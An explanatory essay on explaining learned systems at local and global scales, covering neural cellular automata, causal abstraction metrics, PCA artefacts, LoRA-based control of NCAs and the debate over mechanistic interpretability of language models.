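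∂B/∂t = D_B∇²B + AB² − (γ + α)B

The first term in each equation describes how the chemical spreads out, and AB² is the rate at which a reaction turns A into B. The last terms describe the replenishment of A and the removal of B. With suitable values of the four constants, the chemicals form a maze-like pattern.

Richardson and colleagues solved the equations for 1,024 steps and trained an NCA to reproduce the results. The NCA had two visible channels for the chemicals and six hidden ones. The model they examined in most detail took one step for each step of the equations, but the loss compared the two only every 32 steps. When they ran it from a new starting state for 2,048 steps, twice as long as the training data, its patterns closely resembled the true solution. They conclude that it learned the underlying rules rather than memorising the training runs.

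The NCA learned a rule that behaves like the equations in this test, but it may not have learned the same law, partly because the loss didn't constrain the 31 states between comparisons. Scoring more of the local behaviour doesn't guarantee a better local rule. Comparing the states more often should have constrained the law more tightly, but it made numerical instability more common, and some of those models failed to learn the dynamics at all.

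The hidden channels are another reason for doubt. In the equations, the concentrations of the two chemicals alone determine what happens next. If the NCA's next state also depends on six hidden channels, its rule differs from the equations even where the patterns agree. Training an NCA with only the two visible channels would be a stricter test.

A convincing pattern can also come from the wrong law. When Richardson and colleagues replaced between 20% and 50% of the training signal with noise, the NCA produced patterns that resembled those of reaction–diffusion systems but were not the correct ones. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) makes the related point that a model of a chaotic system can predict trajectories accurately without having accurate derivatives.

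One could compare the laws more directly by giving every cell the same concentrations, so that nothing diffuses. With A = B = 0.5 and the constants used in training, A should fall at a rate of 0.094 and B should rise at 0.063. Repeating this for many concentrations would show whether the NCA has learned the reaction terms, as long as one also set the hidden channels to values they take in normal runs.

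Even an NCA that passed this test would not give a readable law. With eight channels, two filters and 32 hidden units, it has 776 parameters, while the equations have four constants. Models trained from different starting weights also combined the channels in different ways, and these differences went beyond the order of the channels. Richardson and colleagues leave extracting a short equation to future work.

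Other methods obtain readable laws by assuming more about the form of the equations in advance. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Biological 2D+t Reaction-Diffusion Systems* (2026) assumes that a cell population changes through diffusion and growth, learns those two terms from microscope data, and then searches for short formulas that fit them. The formulas reproduced the observed populations, but the method identified diffusion less reliably than growth. *Neural Constitutive Learning for Generalized Reaction-Diffusion Systems* (2026) also fixes the general form of the equations and learns only the parts that differ between systems.

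A local law is easiest to recover when it has few possible cases. *Neural Field Turing Machine* (2025) reports a network that learned rule 110 from recorded runs and stayed correct beyond the length of those runs. The rule has eight cases, so one can check them all. Recovering it does not make rule 110's long-term behaviour easier to predict.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict well without learning the local law in a form that carries over to other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

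Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor. A search for a formula to describe them gave a different result for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

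Good orbit predictions may not require a force law. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately before Newton explained them. The simulation ignored the pull of planets on one another, so each planet retraced the same ellipse. Once a sequence contained a full orbit, a model could predict much of the rest by copying that orbit.

The force test may be somewhat unfair, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Doubling the mass doubles the gravitational force on the planet, but also doubles the force needed to move it in the same way. Even a model that had learned Newton's law might therefore be unable to work out the force from a sequence of positions. The comparison model didn't have this problem because it received the masses. Asking for the planet's acceleration would be fairer.

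But this cannot explain the whole failure. Even without knowing the mass, a model that had learned the law should predict a weaker force at greater distances, yet three of the five formulas do not include distance. The five formulas are also weak evidence that the model contains five laws of its own, because a formula search on poor predictions may fit different errors in each sample.

Vafa and colleagues took models trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. When the models learned other new tasks, they also tended to treat boards more alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. Such models may therefore learn to group boards by their legal next moves. This coarse-graining suits the loss, which scored only the next move,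 but it isn't closed, because two boards with the same legal moves now can allow different ones later.

Building more of the physics into a network can help it recover the underlying law. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network whose design included Newton's laws of motion recovered the law of gravity from orbital data.

### Learning an unfamiliar rule from eight frames

In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) tested whether networks can infer a local rule from the behaviour it produces. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change. Theirs received eight frames of an automaton on an 8×8 grid and had to predict the next eight.

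Each automaton had a rule like Life's, in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and its number of live neighbours. These give 2 × 9 = 18 situations, so a rule is a table of 18 bits, and there are 2^18 = 262,144 possible rules. Half were available for training. The main test used rules from the other half, and its eight frames always contained an example of every situation needed for the prediction.

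The results depended heavily on how Guo and Liu scored them. A standard convolutional network predicted 96.3% of cells correctly but got all 512 cells right in only 18.9% of runs. If its errors had been independent, it would almost never have got a whole run right, so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the runs. A network can therefore score well per cell even if it has learned the wrong rule.

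The same type of network reproduced Life perfectly when it trained on Life alone. Representing a local rule was not the difficulty. Guo and Liu trace the failures to how information moves through the models, and they changed this without replacing the main network:

- One transformer read the grid as a single line of cells, which obscured which cells were neighbours across the edges. It completed 39.1% of runs even for Life, and 95% of its errors fell on the border. Encoding rows and columns separately raised this to 100%.
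- On unfamiliar rules, another transformer rarely connected a neighbourhood with what happened to the cell one frame later. It completed 25.8% of runs. Supplying the previous neighbourhood alongside each cell raised this to 99.9%.
- A diffusion model, which starts from noise and gradually refines all eight future frames at once, was still changing early frames while it worked on later ones. It completed 42.2% of runs of Life, and 99.9% when the same network finished each frame before starting the next.

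Guo and Liu found that a transformer with 2,600 parameters and the right connections was exact on unfamiliar rules, while a standard one with 6.6 million was not. They conclude that "Structure buys reliability, not capability." Their most readable model counts how often each situation led to each outcome and looks up the answer. We can explain how it works because they designed it to work that way.

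Even this model's rule sometimes had a small gap. In the versions that learned to recognise the situations for themselves, each imperfect run missed one of the two rarest situations, each of which affects about 0.2% of cells. Such a gap would seldom matter over eight frames, but in a longer sequence a single wrong cell could change all the frames that follow.

### The systems compared

| System | What the loss scored | What people can explain | Evidence |
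|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 and the Game of Life | No training | The local rule | Each rule fits in a sentence, but no algorithm can predict every outcome |
| Rule 146 | No training | The local rule and the fate of solid blocks | An exact derivation, which leaves out most of the pattern |
| Colour-changing gecko | The final picture | The switching of the whole grid | One persistent loop, in one trained automaton |
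| Recurrent networks that remember three signals | The output | The layout of the whole network's stable states | Similar layouts in most of a large set of networks |
| Language-model agents that choose between two opinions | Each model's text, not the group's behaviour | The behaviour of the group | One curve fitted nine of ten models |
| Logic circuit for Life | Every local case | The function, but not the arrangement of its 336 gates | A check of all 512 cases |
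| Logic circuit for a checkerboard | One bit per cell after the last step | The pattern and probably the local rule | Five gates that also work on a larger grid |
| Logic circuit for a lizard | One bit per cell after the last step | The picture | 577 gates, which take longer to describe than the picture |
| NCA trained on the Gray–Scott equations | States 32 steps apart | The original equations, but not the learned rule | Accurate patterns from a new starting state |
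| Transformer trained on orbits | The next position | The orbits, but not how the model predicts them | Accurate positions and poor force predictions |
| World models built to match neighbourhoods with outcomes | The next frames | The local rule and how the simplest models find it | Nearly all runs exact on unfamiliar rules, over eight frames |

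## How to test whether a simple global explanation is true

The short explanation of the colour-changing gecko is that it has two states and each signal switches it to the other. The evidence is a set of plots and a persistent loop, all from recordings of the automaton. Similar evidence has misled researchers before, sometimes when the wrong explanation fitted the data very well. A stronger test is to disturb the system and see whether the explanation still predicts what happens.

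### Waves and curves that PCA produces from noise

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what principal component analysis (PCA) does to a path with no structure. In a random walk, every step adds a random vector to the present state. If the walk has many steps and far more dimensions than steps, component k holds this share of the variance:

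6/(π²k²)

The first component therefore holds 61% of the random walk's variance and the second 15%. Twelve components hold 95%, however many dimensions the walk has. One of Kvalsund and Stovold's geckos also needed 12 components for 95% of its variance, so that count alone is not evidence of a simple attractor. Their better evidence is that the gecko's motion stayed the same size for 60,000 steps, whereas a random walk would have kept spreading.

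The plots also look orderly. Over a walk of n steps, the position along component k at step t follows cos(πkt/n), which is half a wave for the first component and a full wave for the second. Plotting the first two against each other gives a smooth U-shaped arc. Other pairs give Lissajous curves, which may cross themselves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match to the predicted curves.

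An orderly change of colour can produce the same arc. Suppose 500 cells turn from green to blue one at a time, from head to tail. Two states k steps apart differ in k cells, so the distance between them is proportional to √k, as in a high-dimensional random walk. The shape of a PCA plot depends only on the distances between points, so the path bends into a U even though the colour spreads steadily in one direction.

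Smooth signals can mislead in a similar way. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, discussed in Dyer and Kording's *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), shows that PCA turns smooth or shifted signals into waves. If a single bump f(t) is recorded many times with slightly different delays, a recording with delay s is roughly f(t) − s·f′(t), so the recordings differ mainly by multiples of the slope f′. The slope is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls. PCA therefore produces an up-and-down wave that is in none of the recordings.

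The gecko's main loop is not an artefact of this kind. The waves that PCA finds in a random walk are slow, and the largest completes only half a cycle in the whole recording, whereas the gecko went round its loop 66 times in 20,000 steps. In a random walk, a wave that fast would appear only at component 132, with about 0.003% of the variance. Persistent homology also found the loop from distances in the full space, without PCA. The shapes of paths that the automaton takes only once, such as growth from a seed or recovery from damage, are more doubtful. Their curves in the PCA plane may mean little, although the picture shows where they end.

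### Attractors that exist only in the fitted model

Neuroscientists often fit a recurrent network to recordings of some of the neurons in a circuit and then look for attractors in the fitted network. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested this method in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), using two artificial networks whose mechanisms they knew. Both networks add up an input over time, but one stores the total on a line attractor, while the other passes the signal down a chain of activity patterns, none of which can sustain itself.

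They recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a five-variable linear model to each recording. Both models reproduced the recordings very well and appeared to have a line attractor, although the chain did not have one. In each model, the slowest pattern of activity lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. Other researchers had accepted a ratio of 2 as evidence of a line attractor. A long chain needs many units, so a five-variable model can reproduce its memory only with a pattern of activity that sustains itself.

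Two units are enough to show how large the error can be. Suppose unit 1 drives unit 2 with weight w, both receive equally strong noise, and neither feeds back on itself. If we observe only unit 2 for a long time, the formula that Qian and colleagues derive for the fitted feedback works out as

w²/(w² + 2)

The true feedback is 0, but with w = 10 the fitted value is 0.98, and unit 2 appears to hold a memory 51 times as long as it would on its own.

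Partial observation led to extra stable fixed points and limit cycles in some nonlinear networks, but it did not create false attractors when the connections in the original network were symmetric. Stovold and colleagues recorded every channel of the gecko, so their loop avoids this problem, but a model fitted only to the gecko's average colour might have it.

Disturbing a fitted model can expose such errors. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes models fitted to a simulated zebrafish, whose true circuit the researchers knew. One model largely missed the influence of one group of neurons on another and relied on false feedback within the second group. When the researchers pushed this model into a saturated state and let it relax, it oscillated in a way the true circuit did not. A second model, in which they specified which connections between the groups existed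 but not their strengths, followed the true circuit closely. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) notes that when a model of how a nerve cell fires recovers the cell's hidden states, this does not establish that the model has the right mechanism.

Complete data do not solve the problem either. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, cite a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. Although they could observe all of it and engineers had designed it in orderly modules, the methods did not recover its meaningful higher-level properties. For example, if disabling a transistor stops only one program, the transistor might seem specific to that program, when it is really part of an adder whose result only that program uses.

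### Acting and then summarising

Causal abstraction is a way to state exactly what a correct high-level explanation must get right. It starts with a detailed system M, a simpler explanation E and a map τ from the states of M to the states of E. A macro-intervention ν sets a variable in the explanation, such as "make the gecko blue". A micro-intervention μ realises ν if it puts the system into a state that τ counts as blue. Usually many different micro-interventions do this. The explanation is valid if, for every ν and every μ that realises it,

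τ(result of μ in M) = result of ν in E

In other words, acting on the system and then summarising must agree with summarising the action and then consulting the explanation.

Causal abstraction closely resembles exact closure, which also compares two routes to the same macrostate. However, researchers usually check closure on recorded runs, which contain only states that the system reaches by itself. Causal abstraction also covers interventions that hold a few variables at chosen values while the rest of the system runs as usual.

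*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with a small neural network. The proposed explanation is a circuit that computes whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether those two results are the same. In the network, two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the first two inputs match, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The map from the network to the circuit therefore counts the first pair as matching when the two units are equal.

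To test this, we can give the network the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1. The first pair differs and the second matches, so the answer should be "no". The explanation predicts that setting both hidden units to 0 will make the network answer "yes", and it does.

Setting both units to 5 would also make them equal, but the network would then answer "no". The definition allows for this because the map can be undefined for combinations that no input produces. An explanation can be right about the states a system can reach and wrong about others, so any test must specify which interventions it includes.

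### Measuring how wrong an explanation is

Méloux and colleagues turn the requirement into a score, the causal abstraction error:

CAE = average over ν, μ and u of D( E(Y | do ν), τ(M(Y | do μ, u)) )

Here "do" marks an intervention, Y is the set of high-level variables to compare, u is the background conditions, such as random inputs, and D measures how far apart the two results are. If D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, the error is the share of interventions whose results the explanation predicts incorrectly.

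One can choose the interventions by picking a macro-intervention and then a random micro-intervention that realises it, or by picking a micro-intervention and working out the macro-intervention it corresponds to.

Most explanations leave some variables out, which implies that those variables make no difference. Méloux and colleagues test this claim, called faithfulness, by overwriting the omitted variables with random values in some trials. According to the explanation, this should have no effect, so any change in the result adds to its error.

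They compared this score with more than thirty others on ten systems whose correct explanations were already known. For example, the ideal gas law explains a simulation of gas particles, and a diagram of logic gates explains a simulation of a microprocessor's transistors. They also built six small tests, each with a deliberately broken explanation whose flaw is hard to detect by observation alone.

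| Test | What the system does | What the broken explanation claims | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder | A resource also affects the final number of prey | Only the initial numbers of prey and predators matter | Changing the resource |
| Backup path | The output is 1 if m is 1, or if exactly one of a and b is 1 | a and b have no effect | Changing a without b, or b without a |
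| Wrong intermediate value | m = 2x and z = m + 3 | m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3 | Comparing the values of m |
| False mediator | x affects m and y separately | x affects y through m | Setting m |
| Unreachable state | M is always 0 or 2, and the output is 1 if M is at least 2 | The output is 1 if M is at least 1 | Setting M to 1 |
| Wrong causal direction | x affects y through m | x affects m and y separately | Setting m |

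Only the two versions of the causal abstraction error that include the faithfulness test detected all six failures. Without that test, both missed the hidden confounder and the backup path. Scores based on matching outputs, sensitivity to inputs or stored information did not detect the failures consistently.

Interchange intervention accuracy, a popular causal score for neural networks, detected only the false mediator and the unreachable state. It copies internal values from one run into another and checks only the final output, so it can miss the wrong intermediate value. For example, if we copy m from a run with x = 4, m is 8 in the system and 12 in the broken explanation, but both give z = 11.

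The six tests are strong evidence that leaving omitted variables undisturbed can make one miss an important influence. They are weaker evidence that this score is the best one for trained systems, because Méloux and colleagues designed both the score and the tests, and the tests represent failures that causal abstraction was meant to catch. None of the ten larger systems learned its behaviour from training. In eight of them, the explanation omits no variables that the faithfulness test could disturb, so the test has no effect. In the test with the unreachable state, disturbing omitted variables also made one valid explanation look worse, because the noise sometimes pushed the system into unusual conditions.

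### How many interventions a test needs

If an explanation is wrong in a fraction p of the sampled cases, the chance that n independent interventions all miss the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, we need

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

when p is small. An error in 1% of cases therefore takes about 300 interventions to find.

Méloux and colleagues checked that the number of interventions needed grows in proportion to 1/p. They used transformers compiled to rank the items in a list, so they knew the correct explanation. Their broken explanation gave the wrong rank to the first item whenever it was the smallest, which happens in 1/ℓ of lists of length ℓ. For lists of 2 to 15 items, the number of interventions needed was close to 2.5ℓ, slightly less than 3ℓ because p is not small for short lists. They conclude that this number depends on how rare the error is, not on the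 network's depth or width.

They also report that 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations in their larger systems. By the formula above, 30 interventions would reliably detect an error that affects at least one case in ten, but would miss an error that affects one case in a hundred about three times out of four.

The fraction p depends on how the tester chooses interventions. In the backup-path test, changing a and b together has no effect, because it never leaves exactly one of them equal to 1. A tester who always changed both would have p = 0 and never find the error.

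### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

A causal test depends on the map it uses between the explanation and the system. In *The non-linear representation dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any explanation pass. Philosophers raised a similar worry long before neural networks became common. Geiger and colleagues describe the "triviality arguments" that critics made against early theories of computation. Those theories said that a physical system runs a program if one can match its states to the program's states, and the critics argued that this condition was too easy to meet.

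Suppose we define "green" as any grid that will end as a green gecko if left alone. The damaged blue gecko that regrew as a green one would then have counted as "green" immediately after the damage, and the claim that green geckos stay green could never fail. We would have to run the automaton to find out whether a grid is "green", so the explanation would predict nothing that the run hadn't already shown.

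Méloux and colleagues offer three partial replies:

- Each low-level variable may belong to only one high-level variable.
- The test disturbs the variables that the map leaves out.
- It sets several variables at once, which can reveal interactions that single changes miss.

Another example from Geiger and colleagues shows what the rule that each stored value can belong to only one variable excludes. Suppose a circuit stores the final answer and whether the first pair of inputs matches, but not whether the second pair matches. We can still calculate whether the second pair matches from the two stored values, so a broad definition of abstraction lets us redescribe the circuit as containing a variable for it. The stricter rule excludes this description because the value stored for the first pair cannot also help define the variable for the second.

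These replies barely help with the gecko, because its explanation has only one state variable, colour. A map that uses the entire grid to define colour does not assign any cell or channel to two variables. It also leaves out no part of the grid, so a faithfulness test has nothing to disturb. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their three measures do not eliminate the problem, and they leave the question of which valid abstractions are also good explanations to future work.

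A better safeguard is to choose a simple map first and then test it on new cases. This fits Geiger and colleagues' view that the most useful way to study these questions is through generalisation and prediction. New cases matter because, as *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues, an abstraction can be formally valid for a limited range of inputs and still misdescribe the computation, so that it makes wrong predictions when the range grows. For instance, if the only inputs are 0 and 1, "it copies its input" is a perfect account of a system that squares its input, but it fails when the input is 2.

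Another test is to apply the same kind of map to an untrained system. If the explanation passes there too, it probably passes because the map is flexible.

### A test for the two-colour gecko

No experiment has yet tested the two-state explanation of the gecko in this way. The explanation predicts that a green gecko stays green if left alone and turns blue if it receives a signal, and that the same holds with the colours reversed. These predictions are easy to check. If colour really is the gecko's state, they should be right for many different grids that count as green, including ones the automaton would not produce by itself.

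The map should use only the four visible channels. A grid counts as green if its average squared difference from the green target is below a fixed limit, as blue if its difference from the blue target is below that limit, and as "neither" otherwise. The experimenter can set the limit using undisturbed geckos before the test begins. The "neither" category is needed because a gecko that falls apart or stops halfway between colours should count as a failure.

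The next step is to collect green grids that differ in ways the map ignores:

| Starting grids | How to make them | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Different histories | Take green geckos after 2, 20 and 60 signals, and after 2,000 steps without one | Small differences build up without showing in the picture |
| Noisy hidden channels | Keep the picture and add random amounts to the 12 hidden channels | The colour depends on details that the explanation leaves out |
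| Exchanged hidden channels | Keep the green picture and copy in the hidden channels of a blue gecko | The hidden channels store the colour |
| Regrown geckos | Damage green geckos and keep those that become green again | A gecko can look fully recovered but behave differently |

The first and last kinds of failure have some precedent. Stovold's early automaton returned to a green state that no longer responded to signals, and some of Kvalsund and Stovold's geckos ended in a second, look-alike state after damage.

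Each starting grid then goes through two runs:

1. Run one copy for 300 steps without a signal. It should be green at the end.
2. Run another copy for 150 steps so that it can settle, and send a signal. It should be blue 150 steps later. Then send a second signal, after which it should return to green within another 150 steps.

The second signal tests whether the blue gecko also works as a state. Without it, an automaton that can switch only once would pass the test.

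The two runs take a total of 750 steps for each starting grid. Testing 300 starting grids of one kind therefore takes 225,000 steps, about 11 times as many as in the run that Stovold and colleagues have already analysed. If none of the 300 fails, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1% for disturbances of that kind and size.

The size of the disturbance matters most for the noisy hidden channels. Replacing them with random numbers would probably destroy the gecko, because the cells seem to need them to maintain its shape. The two-state explanation would then fail by the strictest standard of faithfulness, but it is more reasonably read to mean that small disturbances fade and leave the colour unchanged, not that hidden channels have no effect. The test should therefore increase the noise in stages, for example from 1% to 100% of each channel's normal variation across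 living cells, and measure the failure rate at each stage.

The test should also include a case that ought to fail. Stovold and colleagues saved versions of the automaton after 1,000 and 2,000 epochs of training, when the gecko could turn from green to blue but not back. If the test gives those versions a low error, the test is flawed.

Half of the starting grids should be blue, because a test on green geckos alone would miss a general tendency to turn green. Such a tendency is one possible reason the damaged blue gecko recovered in the wrong colour.

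## What explanations at each scale are good for

If the two-colour explanation of the gecko passed such a test, someone could use it to predict what a gecko will do after the next signal. They might also want to control the automaton, for instance to grow a wider gecko, or to be sure that nothing harmful will happen in conditions nobody has tried. A description of the whole grid is often enough for prediction and can guide control. It gives much weaker assurance about untried conditions, which matter a great deal in the dispute over how to explain large language models.

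### Predicting ordinary behaviour

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, define a behaviour as a rule that predicts some aspect of a model's output from its input. An example would be "it replies in the language of the question". They measure how much a rule explains by the information it gives about the output:

I = H(output) − H(output, given the rule's prediction)

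where H is entropy in bits. The result depends on which inputs one considers. If half the questions are in English and half in French, and the model always follows the rule, the rule gives 1 bit of information about each reply. On strings of random characters, it would probably give almost none. Holtzman and colleagues use the term "mechanistic distribution" for the case in which every possible input is equally likely, gibberish included. A rule that works there comes closer to a full reverse engineering of the model.

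They look for rules that are both short and informative, which means minimising

(length of the rule) + α · H(output, given the rule's prediction)

where α sets how much prediction matters compared with brevity. This criterion tends to discard rare exceptions. Suppose a rule says that a model always answers "yes", and the model answers "no" to one question in a million. The remaining entropy is only about 0.00002 bits per question. If describing the exception takes 50 bits, including it pays only when α is above roughly 2.3 million. Leaving it out is sensible for someone who wants to predict ordinary answers, but not for someone who worries about that one question.

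A copy of the model would leave nothing out. Holtzman and colleagues point out that if a model's output involves no randomness, the most informative "behaviour" is the model itself, which brings us no closer to explaining it. A printout of an automaton's weights doesn't bring us closer to explaining the automaton either.

### Controlling an automaton with 320 numbers

A small change to the local rule can control the size of the whole figure, even if nobody understands the rule. Hartl and colleagues showed this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to fine-tune language models. It leaves a network's original weights W₀ alone and adds a correction with a simple form:

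W = W₀ + β · a · bᵀ

Here a is a column of numbers and bᵀ is a row, so the weight in row i and column j changes by β·aᵢ·bⱼ. This is a rank-one change, and a rank-16 change is the sum of 16 such products. For a layer with 96 inputs and 32 outputs, a rank-one change alters up to 3,072 weights but takes only 96 + 32 = 128 numbers to specify. It makes the layer compute one extra weighted sum of its inputs, using b, and add the pattern a, scaled by that sum, to its outputs. The automaton in this experiment has two layers, and a rank-one change to both takes 320 numbers, or 2.6% of its parameter count.

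Hartl and colleagues started with an NCA that grows a 37-by-37-pixel blue fish. They froze its weights and trained two rank-one changes, one for width and one for height, using every combination of five widths and five heights between 25 and 49 pixels. They made the strength β proportional to the logarithm of the scaling factor, so doubling the width and halving it take equal and opposite changes. Applying both changes at once scales the fish in both directions. The method also worked for sizes not used in training, including some outside the training range.

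The same two changes then stretched a different fish, a green lizard and a red fire extinguisher without further training, and mostly preserved their details. This was possible because all four NCAs share the same base weights. Hartl and colleagues had trained these weights jointly on 120 emojis, with a separate rank-16 change for each emoji. They do not expect the two changes to transfer to an independently trained NCA.

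They also froze the shared weights and trained about 25,000 more rank-16 changes, each for a different emoji image. Principal component analysis of these changes found two directions that correlate with the width and height of the figures. The correlations are about 0.7 in size, so each direction accounts for about half the variation in width or height. Hartl and colleagues found other directions by subtracting the average weight change of one group of images from that of another. Moving an NCA's weights along any of these directions altered what it grew:

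| Direction | How they found it | Effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained width and height | Training on one fish at 25 sizes | Stretches or shrinks the figure | Details mostly preserved |
| First two principal components | Analysis of about 25,000 NCAs | Stretches or shrinks the figure | Brightness changes |
| Drawing style | Average of one emoji set minus the average of the rest | Adds a black outline | The figure shrinks |
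| Splitting | Average of split figures minus the average of the rest | Splits a figure in two, or fuses two halves | Fusing can lose details |

### Why control is not yet an explanation

Someone who knows nothing about a radio's circuits can still control its volume reliably with a knob. Similarly, the 320 numbers specify how to change the rule so that a wider fish grows, but we still don't know how the cells of any fish determine when it is wide enough. The wider fish might grow for longer, for instance, or its cells might respond differently to a signal that weakens with distance from the centre. Hartl and colleagues say that these directions remain hard to interpret.

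A rank-one change would be a good place to start looking for the mechanism, because its effect in each layer depends on only one weighted sum of the inputs. Researchers could record this sum in every cell as the fish grows, see where and when it is large, and then hold it constant in some cells to test whether the fish still stretches.

There may also be several ways to control the same property. The principal components that change width and height have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the trained directions. Hartl and colleagues conclude that distinct changes to the rule can have the same large-scale effect. But each component may instead change size through the small part it shares with the trained direction. With a similarity of 0.1, a step of 10 units along the component moves 1 unit along the trained direction, and the rest of the step may have little influence on size. Removing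 the shared part from the component and checking whether the figure still stretches would distinguish the two explanations.

The principal components describe what many figures have in common better than they describe any particular figure. A few components are enough to capture a figure's rough shape, but reproducing its fine detail accurately takes thousands.

Regeneration was harder to transfer. Starting from the shared weights, Hartl and colleagues trained an NCA to regrow after damage, which improved its recovery. From its weights, they subtracted those of an NCA that grows the same figure but had no regeneration training, then added the difference to an NCA for another figure. The resulting NCA was largely dysfunctional. Size may have a convenient control that regeneration lacks, or a single pair of NCAs may be too little data to find one for regeneration.

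### What a few altered cells can do

An accurate description of normal runs can miss a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) studied the digit classifier from *Self-classifying MNIST Digits*, whose cells must all agree on a label. They replaced some of the cells with ones that followed a different rule, trained to make the whole grid report an 8, and left the other cells' rule unchanged. Replacing one cell in a hundred was often enough to make the others agree on the wrong digit. Most digits returned to the correct label after the replacement cells were gone.

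The lizard was much more resistant. With a tenth of its cells altered, it sometimes lost its tail, but in other runs the tail only shrank or the whole pattern became unstable. Attempts to turn it red failed at that level. They worked only when most of the cells were altered, and even then the change did not last.

Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. A digit can change while the automaton is running, and cells far from the change receive information about it only through their neighbours, so every cell must always be able to change its output. The lizard's cells never have to become part of a different figure. This is a plausible hypothesis about how cells use distant information, but it rests on a comparison of two automata that also differ in other ways.

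Neither a global account nor the local rule would have been enough to reveal that so few cells could change the outcome. "The cells come to agree on the digit" is a fair summary of normal runs, but it gives no indication of this vulnerability. Weights provide assurance only if someone can work out what they imply. The researchers had every weight of the automaton, but they learned how vulnerable it was by running experiments.

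Someone who watched only undamaged growth might not be able to tell apart the two NCAs that grow the same figure, one trained to regenerate and one not. Hartl and colleagues report that the two weight changes have a cosine similarity near zero, and infer that the automata work in qualitatively different ways. However, two changes trained in exactly the same way from different random starting values might also have a cosine similarity near zero. Even a real difference between the weights would not show which automaton can regenerate. The simplest way to find out would be to damage both, but the observer would have to think of testing how they respond to damage.

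### The case for starting with a large model's global behaviour

A large language model has billions of weights or more, and researchers disagree about whether to start explaining it from its parts or from its overall behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the internal features and circuits that produce a model's outputs. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against making it a priority. They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They argue that many weak interactions combine in such systems, and that higher-level patterns are the natural place to start.

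Their second argument is that if a paragraph could capture what an advanced model does, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. The advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use may be a paragraph long. This is a good reason to doubt that a short account could cover everything a model knows. The argument is weaker for particular abilities, because a network can need far more parameters to learn a computation than to perform it, as the networks trained on the Game of Life did.

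They also point to the field's record:

- Researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. With a different dataset, it responded most strongly to other kinds.
- A study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, took months to find a group of components involved in one task. Their performance declined when the format of the task changed slightly.
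- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was giving them lower priority.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens them. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove knowledge with dangerous uses. Like the weight changes that widen a fish, the method can influence a global property without a full account of the mechanism. These successes are therefore mainly evidence about control rather than assurance. Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that compressing a model into a short explanation loses the rare cases in which risks often arise, and their objection also applies to short top-down explanations.

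Holtzman and colleagues make a more moderate case, in which the study of behaviour guides the search for mechanisms. They imagine a new kind of language model, the "Newformer", that outperforms existing ones but has a completely different architecture. Methods that depend on the parts of today's models would not work on it, but researchers could still test its behaviour, such as whether it repeats itself or copes with spelling mistakes.

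For example, researchers first noticed that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can copy names and phrases from earlier in a text. This led them to the components responsible, and then to "induction heads", which can continue a pattern that appeared earlier. Without a behaviour to explain, it can be hard to know what an internal measurement means. Several groups found that the vectors representing words in large models point in some directions more than others, treated this as a defect and tried to fix it. Later work suggests that this unevenness may do no harm and might even help.

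### The case for mechanisms

The main argument for studying mechanisms is that two systems can behave identically in every ordinary test and still differ elsewhere. For example, a network might add every pair of four-digit numbers correctly except one. There are about 100 million ordered pairs, so finding the error with 95% confidence would take around 300 million random tests. Someone who could read the part of the network that recognises the exceptional pair might find the error without running any tests.

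But this works only if the explanation includes that part. A researcher who found the circuit for addition, confirmed that it was correct and stopped there would know no more about the exception than someone who had tested a thousand sums. Assurance therefore requires a complete mechanistic explanation, or at least good evidence that whatever the explanation omits has no effect. The BERT and Chinchilla explanations, for example, referred to internal components, but they came from a limited set of inputs and fitted less well outside it, as a purely behavioural explanation might.

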